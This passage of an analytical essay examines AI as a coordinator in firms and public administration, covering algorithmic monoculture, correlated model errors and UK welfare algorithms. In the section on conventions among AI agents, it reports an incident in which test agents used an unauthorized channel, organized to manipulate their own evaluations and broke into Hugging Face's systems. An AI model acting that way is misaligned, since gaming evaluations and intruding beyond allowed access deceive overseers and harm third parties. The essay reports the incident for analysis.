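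Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model may miss part of what Hayek meant. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* describes Hayek as shifting attention from solving a known problem to discovering and communicating scattered knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include the effort of learning local facts, but they treat the resulting knowledge as something somebody holds and can hand over. If tastes in the neighbourhood change every few months, headquarters has to keep collecting that knowledge. Sales data can provide some of it, but can't show which dish customers would have bought if the café had offered it. A manager might learn that by talking to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that centralization may weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills, which would leave less local knowledge to collect.

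### Evidence from firms

The paper's early evidence comes mostly from shops and older software. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central category managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Across the US private sector, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest more in information technology have grown larger.

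This fits the model, but it is weak evidence about AI. Market share is also a poor measure of who makes decisions, since a huge chain could let its store managers decide most things themselves. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence because their software or data links moved decisions away from people on site. The paper's one AI example is less encouraging. In 2025, Anthropic let a language model run a small shop, where it made some absurdly bad choices and failed to make a profit. Models have improved a great deal since then.

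The payments company Block is making a more direct attempt. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha, an adviser at the investment firm Sequoia, describe a plan to have AI do the coordinating that middle managers used to do. They trace hierarchy back to the Roman army and argue that large organizations need layers of managers to pass information up and down because one leader can manage only three to eight people. Block's staff work remotely and leave a written record of nearly everything. AI is meant to use that record to keep a current picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the resources are.

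Block would keep people for ethical decisions, new situations and choices where a mistake could be fatal to the company. Some employees would own a problem for perhaps 90 days, with full authority to draw on other teams. The plan therefore centralizes information but gives certain decisions to individual employees. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this. If headquarters' knowledge becomes easy to transfer, local people can use it, which strengthens the case for decentralization. Who makes the final decision matters little for the second premise. The employees' decisions would fit together because they all consult the same AI-maintained picture, and an error in it would reach everyone.

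Results are scarce so far. Munis (2026) reported that the essay appeared weeks after Block had cut its staff by 40%. In *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, Adams (2026) reported that Dorsey said in August 2026 that the company was developing and shipping products faster, but he has good reason to say so after making such large cuts. Earlier attempts to do without managers went badly. The United Nations University describes an online retailer that replaced job titles and reporting lines with self-governing "circles". About 18% of its employees left, and coordination moved from managers into endless meetings. Dorsey and Botha reply that those companies had no technology that could do the managers' job.

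Wider data show who uses AI at work but not whether AI coordinates their work. In the panel of more than 30,000 US employees used in Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, a little over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently by early 2026, compared with a little over 20% of staff who manage nobody. People who coordinate others are therefore more likely to be frequent users, though many of them may only be drafting emails. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect firms to have fewer layers of management. In its model, managers have to check AI output, which adds to their work, yet each can end up supervising more people.

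### From firms to public offices

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that still favour local decisions. People on the spot do better with rare cases and with anything they have to sense in person. Some decisions cannot wait for a distant controller. A signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, for example, so a rover has to act for itself. Local judgement also helps in turbulent periods. Competition and privacy law can block large pools of data, and many people want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine could do it equally well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. The legal and moral exceptions will not necessarily shrink, and they are especially important in courts and welfare offices.

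Some of the model's terms also change meaning in a public office. A café manager's α measures how well she could do with her own café if talks with headquarters broke down. A caseworker can't take her files and open a rival welfare office, so her α is close to zero, and under the formula even the slightest gain from coordination would justify central control. But offices leave decisions to caseworkers because caseworkers meet the claimants and because the law may require somebody to consider each case individually, not to strengthen the caseworkers' bargaining position. The model also leaves out the claimants, who have only one welfare office, whereas a café's customers can go elsewhere if headquarters misjudges their tastes.

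A public office also has no single quantity to maximize. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute illustrates this with the US Work Projects Administration, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. No common unit measures both, so more computing power can't determine the correct balance. Someone has to choose, and such choices come up at every level of an organization. This objection holds however capable AI is. An AI system could propose a sensible balance, but the office would then have handed over a political decision.

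Offices also coordinate in ways less visible than commands from the top. The essay takes from the political scientist Charles Lindblom the idea that most coordination happens through mutual adjustment, as when a caseworker asks the housing department to delay an eviction until she has decided a claim. An AI system that carries out central instructions perfectly could remove the slack that makes such arrangements possible. It could also make them easier, for example by flagging the eviction date before the caseworker noticed it.

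Officials whose careers depend on what the centre sees will try to influence what it sees. In China, senior officials have judged provinces by statistics such as economic growth, and their subordinates have learned to manipulate the figures. If the centre relies on AI-written reports instead, local officials can flood the system with flattering documents. The Knight essay leaves open whether the centre or local officials would gain.

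### AI as a social technology

The same essay classes AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as a social technology, a systematic means of reorganizing relations among people. All of them let millions of strangers deal with each other by reducing a complicated world to a simpler representation, which the essay calls a coarse-graining. A price leaves out why tin is scarce, and a census category leaves out most of what is true of a household. A language model reduces an enormous body of text to a representation that people can question in ordinary language.

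Simplifications help some people more than others. The essay's example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades. Buyers then knew what they were getting without inspecting each load, which helped everyone who traded honestly. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and they kept the profit. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

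AI can simplify by handling common situations well at the expense of rare ones, because developers train models to do well on average. A caseworker who meets an unusual case may use it to rethink what the policy means, while an algorithm may confidently apply the boundary it learned in training and never signal that the case was unusual. According to the essay, every AI system of this kind will face the problem in some form. An office could test how often it matters in practice by planting unusual cases in the workload and counting how many the system flags, though the answer may change with each new model.

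AI should do well at helping people coordinate when the obstacle is that they use different words. The US armed services have so much trouble with each other's terminology that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardize it. Language models are very good at translating between jargons. But sometimes two services use different words because they do different things, and a smooth translation hides this difference until the operation begins.

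AI can also coordinate people by telling them how a general goal applies to their own task. A senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. If this worked, thousands of people could align their decisions with a document that never mentions their work. But they might get different answers depending on how they phrased the question, and some would learn to phrase it to get the answer they wanted. The offices would then seem coordinated, though each followed its own reading of the strategy.

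The Knight essay cites Brynjolfsson and Hitzig and accepts that, once an organization has made its files machine-readable, AI can go a long way towards combining a filing cabinet in Nebraska with statistics from Florida. But it argues that the combined picture is another simplification with its own blind spots. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what matters survives when someone writes it down and a model condenses it. Most of it probably survives for a shop's stock levels, but much of the reason a claimant missed three appointments may never have entered the file.

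As a coordinator, AI is harder to inspect than prices or grades. Anyone can see a price, and the Chicago farmers could at least read the definitions of the grades, but nobody can yet list all the distinctions a large model makes when it condenses a file. The essay concludes that AI will make bureaucracies harder to steer than either enthusiasts or critics expect, because an official who cannot see what the system filters out cannot easily correct for it. Claimants whose circumstances it filters out would face a worse version of the farmers' difficulty.

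### Conventions among AI agents

Besides helping people coordinate, AI agents can coordinate with each other. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI. The company intended them to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorized channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. They shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed common conventions, and they achieved results that isolated agents probably could not have. They also organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. Around 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

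OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms the breach and adds that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The incident shows that large numbers of agents can build a working division of labour that nobody designed, and that they can coordinate well toward a goal their operator did not want. However, a single incident in a hacking test is weak evidence of how agents would behave in a benefits office.

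Researchers study a much simpler version of this in the naming game. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents meet in pairs, each picks one of two words based on its memory of recent meetings, and both score if the words match. The rules reward only agreement between partners, but the whole group can still settle on a shared word. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), AI agents that reached a common word did so 2 to 28 times faster than the standard mathematical model of the game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions.

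Conventions formed in this way can also change quickly. In one run of the benchmarking experiment, six agents that stuck to a rival word overturned a convention held by a group of 24 within 162 interactions. This was a single run with one model, chosen as an illustration. But *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), written by the researchers who ran an earlier experiment, also reports that small committed minorities overturned established conventions. It responds to critics who suspected that the agents were reproducing what their training data contained about such games. Familiarity with the game might explain why agents settle on a shared word, but it less obviously explains another of the researchers' findings, that groups favoured certain words even when individual agents started with no preference.

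*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed agents running on models from seven families in naming games with no correct answer, and the stronger model's convention took over. The proposed explanation is that all the models tend to repeat the most common word in their memory, but larger ones do so more firmly. If this carries over to real work, the provider of the strongest model in a network could set the conventions for everyone else's agents without trying to, and perhaps without knowing.

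Unlike a convention about an arbitrary word, the conventions agents would form in an office could harm people. Suppose agents at the welfare office and the tribunal pass cases to each other and come to use the label "complex" for files that can wait. The woman's appeal gets the label because of the loan. No official wrote a rule that puts such appeals last, so no one thinks to repeal it. Each new agent picks up the label because the others use it, which is an early form of the lock-in that could make AI's dominance hard to undo.

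Agreement among the agents would not be a sign that the label was right. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) examines whether a consensus among AI agents comes from reasoning, a shared bias or chance. In its experiments, chance mattered less in larger populations and when agents could communicate more, but the consensus could still come from bias rather than reasoning. Törnberg warns that agents built on one model may share its errors, and that more communication can produce a consensus before the agents have explored the alternatives.

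Törnberg proposes seven principles for the institutions in which AI agents work, several of them familiar from courts and science. Agents that evaluate something should record their judgements before they see each other's, and should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. Those affected by a judgement should be able to appeal to someone independent. People should set the purposes and the acceptable risks, and leave agents to work out the methods. Törnberg presents the principles as hypotheses and suggests testing them on matched groups of agents under different rules, because what works for people may fail for AI. For example, an operator can copy an agent or replace it overnight, which weakens the reputations and sanctions that help to keep people honest.

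## Different companies, similar answers

Competition between providers seems like a good reason to reject the third premise, that the AI systems in different domains are the same or alike. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese labs sell capable models. If the welfare office and the tribunal buy from different companies, the tribunal's model should catch the mistake about the relative's loan.

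Offices that use AI can have different things in common. One company may own the different models they use. They may all run the same model, even without a common supplier, since anyone can run a copy of a model whose developer has published it. Or their models may come from different companies but make the same mistakes. Competition law can break up common ownership, and an office can replace a shared model by buying another one, but neither remedy helps if the other models have the same fault.

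### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar mistakes. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole crop if every field grows the same variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term more narrowly, to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

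Suppose 100,000 people are entitled to help with their rent and apply to three agencies, any one of which can provide it. Each agency wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the agencies' mistakes are unrelated, the chance of three wrong rejections is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so 100 people (0.1%) get nothing. If all three agencies use the same model, they reject the same 10,000 people (10%), who get nothing.

Most real cases would fall in between. Perhaps a fifth of the files are hard, and each agency wrongly rejects 40% of those but only 2.5% of the rest. Or perhaps half of each agency's mistakes come from one shared fault, such as the rule about loans, and the other half are unrelated. The correlation in the table is 0 if one agency's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 if the agencies always make mistakes on the same files.

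| How the mistakes are related | Correlation between two agencies | Entitled people who get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0 | 100 |
| Some files are hard for everyone | 0.25 | 1,281 |
| Half come from a shared fault | 0.47 | 5,014 |
| One shared model | 1 | 10,000 |

Each agency makes 10,000 mistakes in every row, so an auditor who checked the agencies one at a time would see no difference. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because only 10,000 people get at least one wrong rejection, compared with 27,100 when the agencies' mistakes are unrelated. Sharing is therefore harmful where a single correct decision would have been enough, as in an appeal, where the tribunal can correct the welfare office's mistakes.

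Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse on average, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which hires first. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared, more accurate ranking. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm has to take the candidate ranked second. If it made its own ranking, it would often get its first choice, and under common models of error, the first choice in an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice in the shared one. If the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the firms, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

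### Fixed places and entitlements

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one however many algorithms the employers use. A shared algorithm only changes who those ten are. The same is roughly true of college places and loans. The loss in average quality is also limited. They cite a result that, when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

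This is a good objection to the arithmetic of the three agencies when places are fixed, as they would be if the agencies were allocating a set number of council flats. It doesn't apply to a benefit that everyone who meets the rules is entitled to, because wrongly refusing one person doesn't free a place for another. Court rulings are mostly like the benefit. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because those fields are structured differently from hiring.

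They make two further points that do apply to public offices. First, people also make correlated errors. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. A fair test would therefore compare AI's errors with those of caseworkers who all learned from the same manual, rather than with the unrelated mistakes in the first row of the table. Second, a single system can combine several algorithms, and in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations such a combination chose better candidates than separate algorithms did. But those algorithms made independent errors, and averaging helps much less if the algorithms all err in the same direction.

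Hedden and Raghavan are most convinced by the objection that monoculture can hinder learning. When everyone follows one source of advice and always picks what currently looks best, an option that starts with a run of bad luck may never be tried again. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups that don't share their results are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. Similarly, an office that always refuses a certain kind of claim never finds out how those claimants would have fared with help, and if every office refuses it, none can learn from the others.

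### One company's hiring models

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. It owned many models, each trained for one client to pick out people who played like that client's current employees. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

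Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have failed all four. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% failed every screening, compared with roughly 0.02% under the same assumption. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and found that for every number of applications, more people failed every screening than the baseline predicted.

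Some of this excess may be justified, since a person who suits none of the jobs should be rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were. For comparison, they reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that rejections by different firms looked independent. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every firm to turn down. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

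The employers' assessments also shared an input, because pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. One poor set of results could therefore count against someone at several employers. A claimant would have a similar problem if the tribunal relied on the welfare office's summary of her bank statements. Two models with unrelated faults could then make the same mistake because they were using the same summary.

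When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people didn't apply for every job, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. These figures come from one vendor's game-based models, not language models, so they can't show whether decisions by competing providers' models would also be correlated.

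### Shared errors across companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, against 13% if models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, against 33% at random.

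Coming from the same company explained only part of this. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often. On the HuggingFace questions, the effect of sharing a company was slightly larger than the effect of accuracy, at about 7 points compared with 5. As models from different companies improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

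Some wrong answers are tempting, so models can give the same one more often than random choice would predict. Accurate models get the easy questions right, and their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and adjusted for how tempting the wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models scored between about 0.09 and 0.17. Pairs whose ordinary writing had the least structure in common scored at the lower end, so an office could use this kind of comparison to choose a second model.

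These scores are much less alarming than 60%, but they measure something narrower. Tieman and Markou estimated how tempting a wrong answer was from how often the other models chose it. When nearly every model chooses the same wrong answer, their agreement is therefore attributed partly to the question rather than to similarity between the models. The claimant's appeal fails whether the welfare office's model and the tribunal's model are unusually similar or have both made a mistake that all models make.

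*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is closer to the tribunal's situation because it tests models as judges choosing the better of two answers. On one dataset, the errors of leading models from different providers had a mean correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and weaker open-weight ones was only 0.07. On a second dataset, the Gemini judges shared hardly more errors with each other than the open-weight judges did. An office could get a more independent check by pairing a strong model with a weak one, but the most independent panel's majority vote was not always the most accurate.

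A simple formula shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of a second opinion. If n models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models when they estimated unfamiliar quantities. At that level, 30 estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise that number above 1.7. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. Small models estimating quantities are very different from a tribunal, but the formula behind these figures applies wherever someone averages answers with correlated errors.

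Models sometimes make the same error because they follow the same convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave a chemical energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. They had done the chemistry correctly but made the same assumption about which unit to use. Counting a relative's loan as income could be a mistake of this kind, in which case a vote among the models would not reveal it.

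Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, using 20 models to rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. When each firm picked its model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview even with 20 firms. If the firms' choices had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When all firms used the same model, far more applicants got no interview. This part of the simulation did not check the models' ratings against human ones, so some of those left out may have been poor candidates.

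When each firm had one job to fill and each applicant could take only one, a shared model did have benefits, as Hedden and Raghavan's argument would predict. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, and people who could send only a few applications were at less of a disadvantage. Firms did best when each used a recent, accurate model from a different company, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. For a single office, better accuracy can easily outweigh some loss of independence.

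### Trading agents

In the studies so far, a model answers a question and nothing changes as a result. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, looked at AI agents whose decisions affect the situation they all face next. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent price trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then split each model's trades into two parts:

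trade = λ × gap + r

The first part is corrective. If a share worth $120 costs $100, buying it pushes the price towards its value, and λ measures how strongly a model responds to the gap. The remainder, r, is everything the gap doesn't explain. If the remainders are unrelated, they cancel out in a large crowd of agents. If their average correlation is ρ and each has variance σ², the variance of their average is:

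(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the number of agents, N, grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second stays the same. In the experiment, a single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010, or nearly half, would remain no matter how many agents were added.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, while having the same provider made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that two strong models from different companies are more alike in this respect than two weak models from the same company. The evidence about capability is reasonable, but the evidence about providers is thin. This analysis used seven models, with at most two from each of four companies, so only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider. The remainder also includes sensible responses to trends and analysts' opinions as well as error, and good traders might agree on those responses.

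Ross and colleagues then ran a simulated market in which one family of models traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. The more AI agents there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. But when every agent read the same eight comments claiming that its estimate of the value was 25% to 30% too high, having more AI agents moved the price further from the true value. With only AI agents trading, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than with only random traders.

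Each run used a single family of models, so this part of the study did not test whether competing companies' models would fail together. It shows that shared information can be as dangerous as a shared model. The market contained one imaginary asset, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields behave the same way. In a welfare system, the closest equivalent would be an outdated guidance note that every office's model retrieves. Using models from different providers would not help much, and an office would need someone to check the note against the law.

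### Forecasts by models and people

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked whether the models' shared errors spread to people. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes to mean that the three models work almost like a single forecaster.

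That figure is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome. If half the events happened and two people gave random, unrelated probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. To show that the models are unusually alike, Spiro would need to apply the same measure to individual human forecasters on the same questions.

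The test of whether errors spread used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards what eventually happened. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no detectable influence. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for only about two months. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to copy them, unlike a caseworker with forty files.

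Spiro found that, before ChatGPT, people already tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. Five areas are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that the models may have learned some of their shared errors from people. If so, replacing caseworkers with AI might increase the correlation between errors by less than we would estimate by assuming that caseworkers err independently. Asking a person for a second opinion on a model's answer would also be a weaker check than it seems.

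### The sameness the argument needs

The third premise depends on whether the models at two points that are supposed to check each other make the same mistakes about the same people, and do so more often than the officials they replace. It does not require models to give the same answers in general. Two competent models should agree on most files because most files have a right answer. Even a modest correlation between their mistakes could be serious. In the example of the three agencies, a correlation of 0.25 left about thirteen times as many people with nothing.

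There is good evidence that models from different companies often share wrong answers on standard tests, and that buying from a second company is a poor guarantee of independence. There is much less evidence on whether models share mistakes more often than people do, and almost none from language models that make decisions in public services. Researchers could test this on old welfare cases in which a higher court later corrected the decision. They would give the same files to several providers' models and to caseworkers and judges who didn't know the outcome, then count how often the first decision-maker and an independent reviewer made the same mistake. If pairs of models did this no more often than pairs of officials, the third premise would lose most of its force in welfare, whoever owned the models.

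## Welfare: AI on both sides of the claim

In a dispute over a benefit, both sides may already be using AI. At any stage of a claim, AI may inform a person who then decides, select which cases a person reviews, or decide by itself.

| Stage | Example | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Chatbots that explain benefit rules | Informs the claimant |
| Application | Chatbots that write claims and supporting letters | Informs the claimant and drafts |
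| Risk scoring | A UK model that scores requests for advance payments | Selects |
| Decision | A UK program that scans claimants' messages for signs of harm | Informs staff |
| Review | A UK trial that picks existing claims for checking | Selects |
| Appeal | Chatbots that write appeals | Informs the claimant and drafts |

None of these programs decides a claim, but *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) notes that a few countries let AI handle routine cases autonomously.

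Official AI advice is still narrow. The UK government is using Anthropic's Claude to build an assistant for its website, but City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services* reports that the assistant will start with career and training advice for jobseekers. The woman with the housing claim would still have to ask an ordinary chatbot about her relative's loan.

Some tools that inform staff help people who might never have asked for help. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to scan about two million messages a month from claimants to their case managers for risk of harm, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025). Another model predicts which child maintenance payments are about to break down, so caseworkers can step in. DWP estimates that this keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears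 and saves the time of 49 full-time staff, according to *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog.

### Choosing which claims to check

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Since 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has re-examined existing claims through Targeted Case Reviews. It is now testing a machine learning model that helps choose which claims to review, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. A member of staff reviews each selected claim and makes the decision, and the model does not stop or change payments itself. DWP keeps some of the model's criteria secret, arguing that this protects the integrity of the benefit system.

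A review is a burden even when it finds nothing wrong. Claimants have 14 days to supply evidence, which may mean finding documents from years ago, and they can lose the benefit if they fail. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów* reports this among other criticisms by the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. Independent research on the reviews has barely begun. The first empirical study, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* by Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

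The group also objects that only 21% of reviews find an error. That figure matches DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which records 1,149,940 reviews by the end of March 2025, 243,600 of which found an error. Some of the errors were underpayments. The share of reviews that found an error fell from 32% in the first year to 20% in 2024–25, below DWP's expectation, according to the NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

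The 21% figure is weak evidence about the model, because the data end in March 2025 and probably describe reviews that DWP chose without the model. If anything, the figure is a reason to choose claims better. If a model had raised the share to 30%, DWP could have found the 187,800 incorrect claims of 2024–25 with about 626,000 reviews instead of 923,630, and nearly 300,000 fewer people would have been reviewed. But DWP could also keep the number of reviews the same and find more errors, which is quite likely given that it wants the programme to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

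Even if a model makes fewer mistakes on average, some groups could still bear more of them. Since 2021, DWP has used a model to score requests for advances, which tide people over until their first Universal Credit payment, and to refer the riskiest to staff, who approve or decline them. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that staff rejected about 7,000 of the referred requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. DWP's own analysis found that the model was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, although those flags were less likely to be correct.

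The model also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. This is reassuring only if staff judged each request on its merits. If they tended to trust the flag, they would have rejected requests from both groups at similar rates even if the model was biased. Outsiders can't check much of this, since DWP blacked out 17 fields in the model's public transparency record.

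In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics, such as age and disability. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the trial, which selects claims for review, and with the advances model, which refers requests to staff before payment. The reply included none of the requested figures.

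### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal

The protection a human decision gives depends on what the decision-maker knows and has time to do. Two earlier scandals did great harm, though the technology involved was far simpler than today's AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office and spread each person's income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then lost their job seemed to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had correctly reported no income and claimed benefits. The government demanded repayment unless people could prove the average wrong. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

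The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and often demanded full repayment over small errors. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority had picked out applications using a risk-scoring model, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the flagged files by hand, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that they had no information about why the model had flagged each file. DWP's assurance that staff will always decide doesn't cover how much they will know about why the model chose a claim.

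A spreadsheet could have done Robodebt's arithmetic, so these cases are evidence about automation and official incentives, and only weak evidence about AI as a main channel. They do show that one bad rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stops it.

### The surge in claims and appeals

Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, argues in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that many public services stay affordable because slow, confusing procedures put off eligible people. Loosemore asked an AI agent whether a house's council tax band, which sets its local tax, was fair. The agent found that the band was higher than all the neighbours' and suggested next steps. Loosemore said that having it write and submit an appeal would take one click and cost about 12 pence.

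Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service. They searched 12 countries and collected 84 potential cases in 11 of them. Nine of the cases were in benefits and social protection. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that requests had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the 2,288 services they considered met all three criteria. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. In 87% of cases, AI made legally sophisticated text easy to produce. Autonomous agents that fill in and submit the forms themselves were not yet evident.

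This method can't show how common such surges are or how much of each one AI caused, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge. Only 25 cases have figures over time, and some of the rises began before ChatGPT. They argue that any other explanation would require officials in many places to have made the same mistake independently. This is a reasonable argument that AI plays some part, but officials read the same news, so their mistakes may not be independent. Those who run an overloaded service may also find it easier to blame chatbots than their own staffing or decisions.

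The most important welfare example is Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits and charge claimants no court fees. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload at some of these courts in 2025, which the courts largely attributed to AI. In Berlin, new cases rose by only about 16%, to 23,265 (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg, 2026).

Emergency applications, which ask a judge for a quick provisional order, grew fastest in 2026. From January to July, they rose by 125% on the year before in disputes with jobcentres, the offices that pay basic benefits. Objections, which the jobcentre itself reconsiders, rose by 31%, and lawsuits by about 19%. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) takes these figures from three organisations that support claimants.

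State justice ministers blame chatbots. taz's *Sozialgerichte sollen vor KI geschützt werden* describes claimants who upload a decision, ask whether they can sue, and immediately get a long application. Hamburg's justice senator said courts now receive 80 pages where one or two would have been enough, and judges must read them closely because not everything in them is nonsense. Hesse's minister said such applications very rarely succeed and cite court rulings that don't exist.

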